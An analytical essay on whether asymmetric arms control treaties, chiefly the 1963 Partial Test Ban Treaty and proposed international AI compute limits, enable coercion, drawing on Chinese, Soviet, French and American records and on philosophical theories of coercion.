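# Asymmetric arms control treaties and the objection that they enable coercion

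## What does it mean to say that an arms control treaty enables coercion?

Arms control treaties are agreements between states to limit the development, number, or use of weapons. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* uses the term broadly enough to cover research and production, and notes that informal understandings have sometimes worked as well as binding ones. Many of these agreements are asymmetric, meaning that they bind only some states, set different requirements for different states, or impose the same rule on states that it burdens unequally.

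Critics of asymmetric arms control treaties often call them unfair, and some say they also help powerful states coerce weaker ones. China made this charge in 1963 against the new partial ban on nuclear tests, which it linked to "nuclear blackmail", meaning the use of threats to extract concessions from states that cannot respond in kind. The charge could also be made against several recent proposals for an international limit on the computing power used for advanced AI. Whether the charge is sound depends on what a treaty can do to a state that never joined it, and on what counts as coercion.

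### Parties and outsiders

The Vienna Convention, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1969, sets out international law on treaties and came into force in 1980. Its text, in the UK government's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Any other state is a "third State", or outsider. A state that has signed but not yet ratified a treaty is not yet a party, but Article 18 obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

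Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without its consent. For a duty, Article 35 requires that the parties intend to create it and that the outsider accept it expressly and in writing. For a right, the outsider's assent is presumed under Article 36 until it indicates otherwise. Once an outsider has accepted a duty, changing it normally requires the agreement of both the treaty's parties and the outsider under Article 37. Under Article 38, however, a treaty rule can bind states that never joined the treaty if it becomes customary law, the general practice that states accept as legally binding.

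Article 52 makes a treaty void if someone procured it by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. It does not mention other kinds of pressure. The same conference also adopted a declaration condemning military, political or economic pressure on states to conclude treaties (United Nations, 1969), but it put the declaration in its Final Act and left the article unchanged. A state that signs for fear of losing its trade therefore cannot call the treaty void under Article 52, as it could if it had signed for fear of bombing. The Convention is not retroactive, so its rules apply to the 1963 test ban only where they restate law that already existed.

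A treaty between two states cannot oblige a third state to do anything, but it may still change what the two are able to do to the third. The law of treaties barely covers that effect, so it does not settle the charge of coercion.

### Three kinds of asymmetry

A treaty has asymmetric membership when it binds some states and not others. New START, the 2010 agreement between the United States and Russia, limited only those two countries' long-range nuclear forces. The parties carried the burden, so outsiders had no reason to complain. Outsiders have more reason to complain when members agree to withhold something from them. For example, the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that limits exports of certain missiles, restrains suppliers but also affects would-be buyers who never agreed to it.

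A treaty has asymmetric obligations when it assigns different duties to different classes of parties. The standard example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids all other parties to acquire nuclear weapons.

Asymmetry in effect is harder to see in a treaty's text because the rule is the same for every state. It arises when a rule, such as the test ban, places the smallest burden on the states that have already done what it forbids.

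### The text of the 1963 test ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it came into force on 10 October. The official text, in the UK government's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964), has five articles.

Article I forbids any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. Underground explosions remain lawful as long as no radioactive debris leaves the territory of the state that conducts them. The treaty does not limit how many weapons a party may build or when it may use them. The article's second paragraph forbids each party to cause, encourage or take part in anyone else's tests of the banned kinds, so the treaty indirectly affects states that have not joined it. China, for example, had no obligations under the treaty, but the Soviet Union would have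 broken it by helping China test in the atmosphere.

Article III of the Partial Test Ban Treaty opens it to all states. Article IV lets any party leave on three months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. No international body verifies compliance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)* explains that each party relies on its own technical means. In practice, this favours states with good monitoring technology.

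The amendment rule in Article II, however, does not treat all parties equally. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all three original parties (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain), so each of the three has a veto. Once a majority that includes those three has ratified the amendment, it takes effect for every party. Only the other parties can therefore be bound by an amendment they voted against. The veto mattered in practice. In 1988 five states asked for a conference to extend the treaty into a ban on all tests, but the conference met in January 1991 and ended in deadlock.

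The treaty's effects were asymmetric, as the test counts show. Between 1951 and 1958 the United States carried out 166 tests in the atmosphere, the Soviet Union 82 and Britain 21. All 22 underground tests in those years were American. A state that had not yet tested gave up the technically easier way of learning to build a bomb when it joined, whereas the three original parties gave it up after they had collected the results.

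### Threats, inducements and exclusion

Most later philosophical work on coercion starts from the American philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". On Nozick's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, coercion works through the victim's will. One agent attaches a bad consequence to an action, and the other avoids the action because of it. Threats are hard to tell apart from offers because both have the logical form "I will do this if, and only if, you do that." For example, a robber and a company selling a lifesaving drug might both propose "your money or your life".

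We distinguish threats from offers using a baseline, the situation against which we measure whether a proposal would leave someone worse off. A robber who demands a wallet is making a threat, because people who keep their wallets normally come to no harm. A travel agent selling a holiday is making an offer, since customers normally don't get a holiday without paying for it.

The same test, applied to states, distinguishes three things that critics of treaties tend to confuse. "Give up the island or we will bomb your ports" is coercion if the other side gives way. "Join the treaty and we will share reactor technology" is an inducement, provided that the other state would not have had the technology anyway. A group of states that refuses to sell to outsiders, and asks nothing of them, is practising exclusion. Exclusion can do more damage than many threats, but the outsider cannot end it by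 meeting a demand. It starts to become coercion when the sellers tell the outsider to sign or lose a supply that it would otherwise have had.

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which is ambiguous. Kiener's *Coercion* illustrates the ambiguity with Nozick's case of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The promise is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick chose between the two baselines by asking which one the recipient prefers, and the slave prefers the moral one.

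Later writers disagree about whether to define coercion in moral terms. Alan Wertheimer did, arguing that a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be. Others reject this because a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone, even though the officer is right to do so.

The most useful baseline for treaties is usually the world without the treaty. It assumes nothing about who deserves what, so pressure on an outsider can count as coercion whether or not it is justified. But this baseline has the weakness that the slave case exposes. Suppose a nuclear state was already threatening its neighbour before any treaty existed. The threats would continue without the treaty, so by this baseline they make the neighbour no worse off, and it would be absurd to conclude that they are not coercive. We therefore need two comparisons.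 To decide whether a threat is coercive, we compare the target's position with what it would be if nobody were threatening it, and to decide whether a treaty enables the threat, we compare the threatener's power with and without the treaty.

David Zimmerman imagined a destitute person on an island who is offered work for very low pay by an employer who has been preventing anyone from building boats. Zimmerman called the offer coercive because it should be compared with the person's situation if the employer did not interfere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the dispute over whether such offers are coercive may be largely verbal, and the coercion lies in stopping the boats. Either way, states that jointly cut off a supply and then offer it back to anyone who joins them are in the employer's position, and calling the offer an inducement does not settle whether they are coercing others.

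Most theorists also hold that coercion has to succeed, so a threat that the target defies is only attempted coercion. The objection to asymmetric treaties does not need that condition, because a government that used a treaty to back up a threat and failed would still have shown that it saw the treaty as a source of leverage.

### The objection, premise by premise

Put as an argument, the objection needs four premises.

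1. The treaty leaves its strong members the capability that matters.
2. It takes from others the means to resist.
3. The strong members will use the advantage.
4. The treaty adds to what they could have done anyway.

The first can mostly be checked against a treaty's text. The test ban passes easily, since it did not limit the arsenals of its original parties and allowed them to keep testing underground.

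The second is more complicated than it looks because a treaty may make a weapon slower or more expensive to acquire without making it impossible to get, and a state without the weapon may have other protection, such as a powerful ally.

The third premise shifts the argument from what states can do to what they will do. Unequal power does not amount to coercion by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications for theories of coercion* makes this point about rich and poor countries. Nuclear threats have a special credibility problem, because carrying one out may be ruinous for the state that made it, and a target that knows this may refuse to comply. A defender of the objection can reply that weak states often give way before anyone has threatened them, which is plausible but hard to document.

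The fourth premise is the easiest to forget. The United States could threaten China with nuclear weapons in 1962, before the test ban. If it could do so just as well in 1964, the treaty did not enable coercion, however unequal its terms. The ban may even have made coercion harder, since without it the strong states would also have kept testing in the open air and might have lengthened their lead.

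A treaty that meets only the first two premises is unfair, perhaps badly so. The objection that it enables coercion also needs the third premise, because otherwise nobody exploits the advantage, and the fourth, because otherwise the complaint is about a distribution of power that the treaty did not create.

The argument also depends on whether the alleged victim is a weaker party to the treaty or a state outside it. For weaker parties, the second premise is straightforward, because the treaty's text forbids them something. But they consented to that restriction, and a withdrawal clause like the test ban's lets them regain their legal freedom in three months, though not the years of work they missed. The critic then has to show that their consent was not genuine or that the consequences of leaving would be too severe. The moral complaint is stronger for outsiders, because they never agreed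 to the treaty. Under Article 34, however, the text does not bind them. France and China, for example, stayed outside the test ban and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The critic must therefore show that the treaty weakens outsiders in some other way, such as through a promise among the parties to withhold help, joint pressure, or a new customary rule.

### Compute, chips and thresholds

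The AI proposals would control computing power, or "compute". Developers train a large AI model by running a vast number of arithmetic operations on thousands of specialised chips, and models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes FLOP, the total number of operations in a training run, from FLOPS, the number a machine performs each second. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because chips are physical goods with a concentrated supply chain, which inspectors can detect and count and suppliers can refuse to sell. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act already has one. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a general-purpose model trained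 with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter rules, under a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and keep any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025) inside monitored facilities. The research group Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 500 times the proposed ceiling. The proposal would still allow the use of current AI, so a state whose developers had exceeded the ceiling before the ban would keep the benefit, much as the nuclear powers kept the results of their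 tests.

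## Why did China call the 1963 test ban a tool of nuclear blackmail?

American, British and Soviet negotiators initialled the test ban in Moscow on 25 July 1963. Six days later the Chinese government rejected it as a "dirty fraud", and attacked the treaty again in October 1964, on the day of China's first nuclear test. In 1963 China had no nuclear weapons but was trying to build them. It faced American nuclear forces to its east and south, and was quarrelling with the Soviet Union, its only nuclear ally.

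### The quarrel with Moscow

According to the Chinese government, the Soviet Union agreed on 15 October 1957 to help China with "new technology for national defence", including a sample atomic bomb and data on how to make one. That December, the Chinese Government (1957) announced its support for a Soviet proposal to halt nuclear tests.

Soviet help with China's atomic bomb ended on 20 June 1959. In a letter of that date, the Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (1959) pointed to the arms talks under way in Geneva. It wrote that if Moscow gave China a bomb, Western governments could abandon a test ban accord and blame the Soviet Union for destroying it. The committee also promised that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect the whole socialist camp if war came.

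If the letter gave the real reason, the prospect of a test ban hurt China four years before there was a treaty. But the stated reason may not have been the real one. China later said that Moscow had broken the agreement as a concession to the United States, shortly before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, went there to meet President Eisenhower. In *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition of a Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, the State Department's intelligence chief, Hughes (1963), pointed to Soviet disarmament proposals from as early as 1956 that seemed to work against China getting a bomb.

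In 1962 the Soviet Union told China privately that it was discussing the spread of nuclear weapons with Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state. China sent three protests between September 1962 and June 1963, writing that it would not tolerate a Soviet-American treaty that took away its right to resist American nuclear threats. China therefore objected before the treaty was written, and would probably have opposed almost any test ban that the two powers negotiated without it.

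### The charges of July and August 1963

China's statement of 31 July stressed that the Soviet Union had recently shared its view. The CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963) gives the quotations. In August 1962 the Soviet delegate at Geneva, Kuznetsov, had rejected a British-American draft for a partial ban because it "legalized" underground tests, with which the United States could keep improving its weapons. Khrushchev had said something similar in September 1961. Moscow replied on 3 August 1963 that science and technology develop "tempestuously", so that what was unacceptable yesterday might be useful today, which admitted the change of position without explaining it.

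In its July statement, China also complained that the treaty separated ending nuclear tests from abolishing nuclear weapons. Taiwan Today, a magazine from the rival government in Taiwan, quoted the statement as saying that the treaty legalised the manufacture, stockpiling and use of nuclear weapons by the three powers. This is weak as a legal claim, because no earlier treaty had forbidden those things. It makes more sense as a political claim, because fallout gave people everywhere a reason to care about testing, and a treaty that ended most of it might also end the pressure for anything more.

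The United States and China had no diplomatic relations, so their ambassadors to Poland met in Warsaw. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) summarises their meeting of 7 August. China's ambassador, Wang Bingnan, told his American counterpart, John Cabot, that the treaty denied peace-loving countries adequate means of protecting themselves against nuclear threats. The threats he listed were fortifications on Guam, units with nuclear weapons in Korea and Taiwan, aircraft carriers and submarines in the Pacific, and manoeuvres with nuclear weapons close to China. This was the most concrete evidence China offered that it was in danger, but the American forces were there before the treaty and would have been there without it.

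Wang also questioned how a few nuclear powers could make decisions that affected everyone. President Kennedy had warned in a broadcast of nuclear weapons in the hands of countries "stable and unstable, responsible and irresponsible", and Wang called this the tone of a "world overlord".

Chen Yi, the foreign minister, was more direct with Pakistan, a friendly government. The Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963) shows that he told Pakistan's ambassador on 12 August that China could not sign because the treaty was "targeted against us". He said it would create a nuclear and political monopoly, mainly an American and Soviet one, and that the United States might then give nuclear weapons to India. China had fought a border war with India the year before, and Pakistan feared India too, but the ambassador said that staying out would be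 difficult and that Pakistan planned to sign and publish a statement of its reservations.

On 15 August the Chinese government made public that the Soviet Union had withdrawn its assistance in 1959. It accused Moscow of trying to subdue China by cutting off this assistance and, when that failed, of joining the Americans "in exerting pressure on China". It said it had given up hope of Soviet help in developing its own nuclear strength. According to the Soviet reply, the Chinese were saying by 1 September that they would build a bomb even if it took 100 years.

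### Zhou Enlai's argument to the Kenyans

On 5 September 1963, Premier Zhou Enlai explained China's whole case against the treaty to visitors from Kenya, then a British colony three months from independence. The Wilson Center's *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation (Excerpt)* (1963) contains the conversation in Chinese and English.

Zhou first argued that the nuclear powers had given up nothing they needed. Zhou said they had already stopped atmospheric testing, partly because people everywhere opposed it and partly because they had the essential data. The test counts from the 1950s partly support this. But both superpowers had tested in the atmosphere as late as 1962, and Zhou also complained that the Americans were keeping a Pacific site ready in case they wanted to start again, which they would hardly have done if they had no further use for such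 tests. The Soviet government thought that, without the treaty, atmospheric tests would have resumed in 1963 or soon after.

Everything else, Zhou went on, stayed legal. The powers could use nuclear weapons, test them underground, produce them, stockpile them and send them abroad. The treaty's text supports all of this, and Zhou noted that American officials from Kennedy down had been saying the same thing since the signing, to reassure their own public. (The last clause is a guess at their motive, but the speeches did come while the Senate was considering the treaty.)

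Zhou also compared the two sides' allies. The United States could give France the data that would spare it from testing in the atmosphere, and it was planning a multilateral nuclear force with its NATO partners, which Zhou described as a way for every member to get nuclear weapons. He said the socialist countries had no such right because the Soviet Union had undertaken an obligation. He was partly right. The treaty forbids parties to help with anyone's atmospheric tests, but it does not stop them from handing over weapons or designs. It therefore left Moscow as free to arm China as Washington was to arm France, but for four years Soviet policy had been to withhold the bomb from China.

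Those who signed, by contrast, had bound themselves. Zhou told the Kenyans that peace-loving signatories had "no right to possess nuclear weapons", which is wrong because the treaty restricts only testing. He added that signatories could no longer object to what the Americans did, and cited the Soviet Union's silence as proof. Pakistan's planned statement is a counterexample. It called for an end to underground tests, a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons and the eventual destruction of all of them, and warned that the treaty would become worthless without these steps.

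Zhou reached the charge of blackmail by elimination. He argued that the Americans did not intend to fight a nuclear war but were not willing to abolish nuclear weapons, so the weapons must be for blackmailing countries that had none, especially small and weak ones in Asia, Africa and Latin America. This argument leaves out an obvious third purpose, which is to deter another nuclear power. China claimed that kind of defensive purpose for its own bomb a year later.

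Last, Zhou said that a weak state could obey and sign, tying its own hands and feet, or it could refuse. (The English translation uses "listen", but the Chinese, *tinghua*, means to be obedient.) If it refused, the nuclear powers would blackmail it, because it had no nuclear weapons, and call it a "warmonger".

This dilemma is flawed because Zhou had already said that states that signed would still face blackmail. If so, the danger does not depend on whether a state signs. A weak state is exposed because it has neither a bomb nor a reliable protector, and that was true before anyone drafted the treaty. For Kenya, which had no prospect of a bomb, the treaty changed very little either way. China was in a different position because it could refuse to sign and go on to build and test a bomb. It had chosen to do this, but Zhou did not list it among the options.

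The published record of the talk also contains no case of a nuclear power threatening a state for refusing to sign, which would have been clear coercion.

Zhou's claim about name-calling was better supported. On 1 August, the day after China rejected the treaty, Kennedy spoke of the danger if, ten years later, China had the bomb and its government was still "determined on war" as the route to final victory. Two weeks later the State Department said that the Chinese had exposed themselves to the world's indignation by denouncing the treaty. Refusing to sign therefore did hurt China's reputation, but it is doubtful that this counts as coercion. The criticism made China worse off, and signing would have ended at least some of it, but governments criticise one another all the time and few people would call that blackmail.

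### What China proposed instead

China did not simply say no. Zhou (1963), in *Letter to All Government Heads*, sent every government the proposal that China had made on 31 July. All countries would declare that they would not use, make, test, stockpile, import or export nuclear weapons, and would destroy those that existed together with the means of delivering them. Four measures would come first:

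- the dismantling of all military bases on foreign soil, and the withdrawal of all nuclear weapons from abroad
- nuclear-weapon-free zones in Central Europe, Africa, Latin America and the Asian and Pacific region, with the last to include the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan
- an end to exports and imports of nuclear weapons and of the data for making them
- an end to all nuclear tests, including underground ones

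A conference of all heads of government would discuss the plan. In Warsaw, Wang handed Cabot a similar draft joint announcement. Under it, the two governments would jointly propose the Asian and Pacific zone, and the United States alone would withdraw all its bases, nuclear and conventional, from the areas around China.

As written, these terms would have required China to give up its own bomb and the United States to give up its bomb, its missiles and its military position in Asia. The proposal has no provision for inspection, and Cabot told Wang that general disarmament was impossible without verification. Leaders in Beijing are very unlikely to have expected Washington to accept.

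The proposal shows that both sides were willing to proceed by stages but disagreed about who should give something up first. A ban on atmospheric tests mainly constrains states that have yet to develop a weapon, whereas a withdrawal of weapons from abroad constrains states that already have them. After China's own test, the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) suggested a different "first step", a pledge by existing and imminent nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries or each other. Such a pledge addresses blackmail more directly than a test ban does. However, there is no penalty for breaking it, and a state that would threaten its neighbours with nuclear weapons might not feel bound by it.

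### How far the Soviet replies met the charge

Moscow did not dispute that the treaty left the strong powers their weapons. Its reply of 21 August, quoted at length in NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*, said that the hands of the United States "were not bound in this respect before the signing" either. The Soviet Union, too, could still test underground, add to its stockpile and use its weapons against an aggressor. Moscow thus conceded the objection's first premise, that the strong members keep the capability that matters. But its point that the United States already had this freedom before the treaty is also the best answer anyone gave to the claim that the treaty added to the strong members' power. The Chinese statement of October 1964 complained that the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests since the signing, but it could have done so without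 the treaty.

The fullest reply to China's charge is the Soviet Government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963), which appeared in Moscow newspapers on 21 and 22 September. It said that the treaty imposed "identical obligations on all the parties" and gave none of them a one-sided military advantage. The first claim is true except that the three original parties kept a veto over amendments. But identical obligations do not answer China's point that the same rule hinders a latecomer more than a state that has already conducted hundreds of tests.

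The Soviet government compared its military position with that of the United States. It said that Soviet nuclear power rested mainly on types of weapon that underground tests do not improve, and that the Soviet Union was ahead in those types. This may answer Kuznetsov's objection of the year before, but it does not address the gap between the nuclear powers and all other countries, which was the subject of Zhou's talk to the Kenyans.

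Moscow offered to protect the socialist states that had no bomb. It said Soviet nuclear power could "wipe from the face of the Earth" any state or coalition that attacked the socialist countries. If that promise was reliable, the alliance gave China a way to resist threats, and the treaty had not left it defenceless. The Chinese denied that it was reliable. At an anti-nuclear conference in Hiroshima on 5 August, a Soviet delegate claimed that Moscow had saved China more than once. The Chinese delegate called this an insult and said that China could not trust the Soviet shield.

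The Soviet government then gave support to China's argument. On 21 August it said that the Chinese leaders could make their "rude attacks" only because Soviet might kept them safe. Hughes noted that the same statement made protection conditional on the socialist camp being "regarded as a single whole", and read this as an implied threat to withdraw it. A state in a bitter quarrel with its protector has good reason to want its own weapons. But Zhou told the Pakistani ambassador on 12 August that the alliance would come into effect if the United States attacked, whatever Khrushchev personally wanted. Either Zhou believed this, and China was less exposed than it claimed in public, or he wanted a government with ties to Washington to believe it.

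The Soviet government also argued that two or three bombs would exhaust China's economy without making it safe, and that the imperialists would aim more bombs at it in return. It quoted Mao as saying in September 1958 that China need not produce such expensive weapons while the Soviet Union had them. This economic advice may have been sound, but it is irrelevant to whether the treaty helped anyone coerce China. Moscow's warning about a chain reaction was more relevant. If the Soviet Union armed its allies, it argued, the United States would arm West Germany and Japan, and the danger of nuclear war would grow. Moscow was giving a reason to accept an unequal distribution of weapons, without denying that it was unequal.

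The Soviet government answered the charge that the treaty was a fraud by calling it a first step that would build trust and make full prohibition easier. It reminded Mao that he had signed a 1957 manifesto demanding an end to nuclear tests "as a first step". Nobody could have known in 1963 whether the partial ban would lead to a full one. States did not adopt a treaty against all nuclear explosions until 1996, and it is still not in force, so Zhou's suspicion about the next step was reasonable. This does not prove that the partial ban caused the delay, because without it the powers might have agreed on nothing at all.

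Finally, Moscow pointed out that more than 90 states had signed by late September, including most of the newly independent states of Asia and Africa. This is evidence that other weak states did not see the treaty as a trap, or thought fallout was a worse problem. It is weaker evidence that every state signed freely, since the Soviet government itself wrote that some had felt "compelled to join" for fear of political isolation. Moscow meant West Germany and Franco's Spain, and was proud that they had felt this pressure. But Zhou described similar pressure to the Kenyans when he said that refusing to sign would damage a state's reputation.

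China had a fair case that the treaty deprived weak signatories of the means to resist, although they could leave on three months' notice. It had very little basis for saying the same of itself. The Soviet government agreed that the decision to build a bomb was China's own, and Hughes judged that the treaty did not slow the Chinese programme but cast "some onus" on China for pursuing it. China's October 1964 test confirmed that the treaty had not slowed the programme.

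Neither side proved much about whether the strong would use their advantage. China had shown that American nuclear forces were nearby, but it inferred how the United States would use them from its belief that imperialism was aggressive by nature. Moscow could not consistently object to that inference, because it shared the belief and said that only Soviet power kept imperialism in check. The weakest part of China's case was the claim, implied by the word "tool", that the treaty made blackmail easier. China could point to the loss of public pressure and to its own isolation, but it had not shown that either made an American nuclear threat more likely to succeed.

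### The American denial

In mid-August Peking Radio accused the United States and the Soviet Union of colluding "to bind China hand and foot". According to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*, a State Department spokesman answered on 15 August that the treaty was "international co-operation for peace and not collusion against anyone". The spokesman said American policy was to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but Washington and Moscow had no specific agreement about it. When a reporter asked whether the United States could still give weapons or nuclear secrets to France, which had refused to sign, the spokesman replied only that the treaty dealt with testing.

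That reply did not answer Zhou's point about allies. The denial of a formal agreement was probably accurate, and so was China's belief that the two powers had been discussing the subject. Two powers can also each find a treaty useful against a third state without having agreed to use it that way. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, cabled from Moscow on 18 July that Khrushchev's "first preoccupation" was the battle with the Chinese Communists. Hughes likewise concluded that Moscow was using China's refusal to sign to isolate it. So Chen Yi had some reason, as far as Soviet motives went, to call the treaty "targeted against us." American motives are a separate question, and American officials were secretly discussing China's bomb when their spokesman spoke.

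### Self-interest on both sides

China's motives were mixed. NZPA-Reuter's *Bomb for China* reported that in October 1963 Chen Yi answered Soviet taunts about China's poverty by telling Japanese journalists that China must have modern weapons "even if China has to go without trousers". Chen also told them that the first test was several years away, but it took place within twelve months.

In *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone*, Sinha (1964), an Indian foreign ministry official, cited another of Chen's remarks from the same interview, that nuclear weapons were "a mark of a first-class power" and China needed tests for its prestige. Sinha thought the Chinese disarmament proposals were purely tactical. From 1958 China had called for a nuclear-free zone in Asia to keep American missiles out of Japan and South Korea until it had its own bomb, and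 it gave the idea little publicity at home. On this reading, China's sweeping plan of July 1963 was meant to discredit the test ban and excuse the Chinese bomb in advance. India had lost a war to China fourteen months earlier, so Sinha was not neutral, but Chen's remark about prestige supports his view.

China's self-interest does not make its argument wrong. Most of its claims about what the treaty permits are right, and anyone can check them against the text. Its claims about American intentions depend much more on trust, so its eagerness to test is a reason to treat them with caution. The Soviet Union was at least as self-interested. It wanted to remain the only nuclear power in the socialist camp, and it had called a partial ban one-sided until it decided to sign one.

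China's interests also differed from those of the weak states for which it claimed to speak. In its statement of October 1964, China argued for breaking the nuclear monopoly: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." Once the opponents of the nuclear powers also had the bomb, China said, blackmail would no longer work so well. But the same statement repeated Mao's saying that the atom bomb is a "paper tiger" and insisted that people, rather than weapons, decide wars. If so, nuclear blackmail should not have worked very well to begin with. China was at least able to build a bomb of its own, whereas Kenya was not, and China did not offer to defend Kenya with Chinese weapons. It offered such countries encouragement, another invitation to a summit, and a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons.

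## How did France and the non-aligned states judge the test ban?

France, which had exploded its first atomic bomb in 1960, also refused to sign the test ban. President Charles de Gaulle announced this on 29 July 1963, two days before China's statement. France was an American ally, so comparing its refusal with China's helps to separate the treaty's effect on outsiders from what the United States did to its enemies. Most other governments signed, including most of the non-aligned states, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc. China claimed that the treaty would expose these states to blackmail.

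### De Gaulle's refusal

De Gaulle told reporters that the ban would neither remove the danger of nuclear war nor slow the arms race. Time's *Ring-Around-the-Rockets* quotes him as saying that it "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us". He said France would still acquire the weapons that the other powers had, because without them it would no longer control its own security and independence. He suggested a four-power conference on practical steps, such as dismantling nuclear delivery systems.

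The French Foreign Ministry's *Dépêche circulaire du Quai d'Orsay sur les expériences atomiques françaises* (1963), sent to all French diplomatic posts on 7 October, gives the argument at more length. The ministry wrote that the treaty did not destroy, limit or control any kind of weapon. It said the nuclear powers remained free to improve their weapons by testing underground and to enlarge their stocks, and that the treaty's most obvious consequence was to "crystallise" the American and Soviet arsenals at their present level. Taken literally, these points conflict, since an arsenal that can grow is not frozen. The ministry's case is stronger as a complaint about the gap between the two powers and everyone else. It came close to saying this later in the circular, when it wrote that the Americans and the Soviets had tested so much that they could stop atmospheric tests without endangering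 their security.

Zhou had told the Kenyans much the same a month earlier. France, like China, had taken its position before the treaty existed. In its March note *Position française sur le désarmement* (1963), the ministry said that a halt to tests was not really disarmament, because the stockpiles would remain.

China and France disagreed about how the treaty affected them. China said that it helped the United States to threaten China. De Gaulle found it satisfactory that the three powers would stop some of their tests, and said that France would stand with the United States in a war. But he objected that others were deciding Europe's future without France. The Soviet Union wanted to follow the test ban with a non-aggression agreement between the two alliances, and de Gaulle compared this to Yalta, the 1945 conference where the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain discussed Europe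 without France. After listening to him, Gillie wondered in *Presidential Question Marks*, a report from Paris, whether the "two boss-powers" might form a kind of trade union against their smaller allies.

De Gaulle's remark that the treaty could not inconvenience France counts against China's case, because he too was an outsider with a nuclear programme and many of the same complaints. But he had an obvious motive for sounding unconcerned, and his diplomats were more worried. The Foreign Ministry sent its circular because it saw a campaign forming against the tests that France planned in the Pacific. The ministry complained that Britain had developed its bomb with a similar programme and had not met such protests. Some of the difference must come from the treaty, which made France one of very few governments still defending atmospheric tests, but people around the Pacific would have worried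 about fallout anyway.

Some in Paris disagreed with de Gaulle. One deputy in the Assemblée nationale conceded that the treaty "somewhat" enshrined the superiority of the two great powers, but regretted that France had stayed out alongside Communist China. Socialist and centrist deputies applauded his regret. He called the agreement "psychological disarmament".

### The American offer to France

The United States began trying to persuade France to join a test ban before there was a treaty. On 14 June 1963 the State Department told its ambassador in Paris, Charles Bohlen, to say that if France joined, it would be necessary to take account of "the needs of France". Bohlen told the French foreign minister that he took this to mean American help if joining set back France's technical progress. Kennedy made the offer himself in *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, which reached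 de Gaulle's office on 25 July, the day the negotiators initialled the treaty. He acknowledged that France would lose one way of learning about nuclear weapons, and wrote that the United States would explore alternatives that might make French tests in the banned environments unnecessary.

Kennedy deliberately kept the offer vague. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* shows that Bohlen had complained of the offer's "fuzziness", which he feared the French might exploit later, but Kennedy and his advisers decided against more precise wording.

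This was an inducement rather than a threat, since France did not already have the American data and could keep testing if it refused. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France* reports that Kennedy, at a press conference on 1 August, recognised France as a nuclear power under the American law that permits sharing secrets with such an ally. But he linked any help to French cooperation in NATO's nuclear defence. De Gaulle had already turned down American Polaris missiles on similar terms. He wanted a force that France could use when the United States would not, and putting it under NATO would have defeated that purpose.

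In *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22*, Under Secretary of State George Ball had advised against offering France any nuclear help. He warned that such help would lead China to press Moscow harder for the same, and that West Germany would come to resent a treaty that condemned it to permanent non-nuclear status while France got assistance. The offer would also suggest, he wrote, that "Western white nations" would share the bomb only with one another. In *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle* (1963), written on 8 August, Ball added that de Gaulle would accept help only without political conditions.

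Ball also thought France's difficulties were useful because, he wrote, more delay and expense would put more pressure on de Gaulle to cooperate in the alliance. He expected most of the world to "queue up" to sign, after which France's African partners and European neighbours would make it harder for de Gaulle to hold out. This is good evidence that a senior American official saw the treaty as a source of pressure on an outsider, even a friendly one. However, Washington could have withheld its data without any treaty, so only the pressure from other signatories depended on the ban. That pressure did not work, as France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974.

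France and China had the same legal position. Both were outside the treaty and intended to test in the atmosphere, and Article I forbade the parties to help either of them do so. But Washington treated them differently. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), Kennedy had his negotiator sound out the Soviets about joint action against China's nuclear programme while the United States was offering to meet France's needs. His advisers also decided to ask Moscow not to comment if de Gaulle refused to sign. If the Soviets criticised France anyway, the United States would make a similar statement about China.

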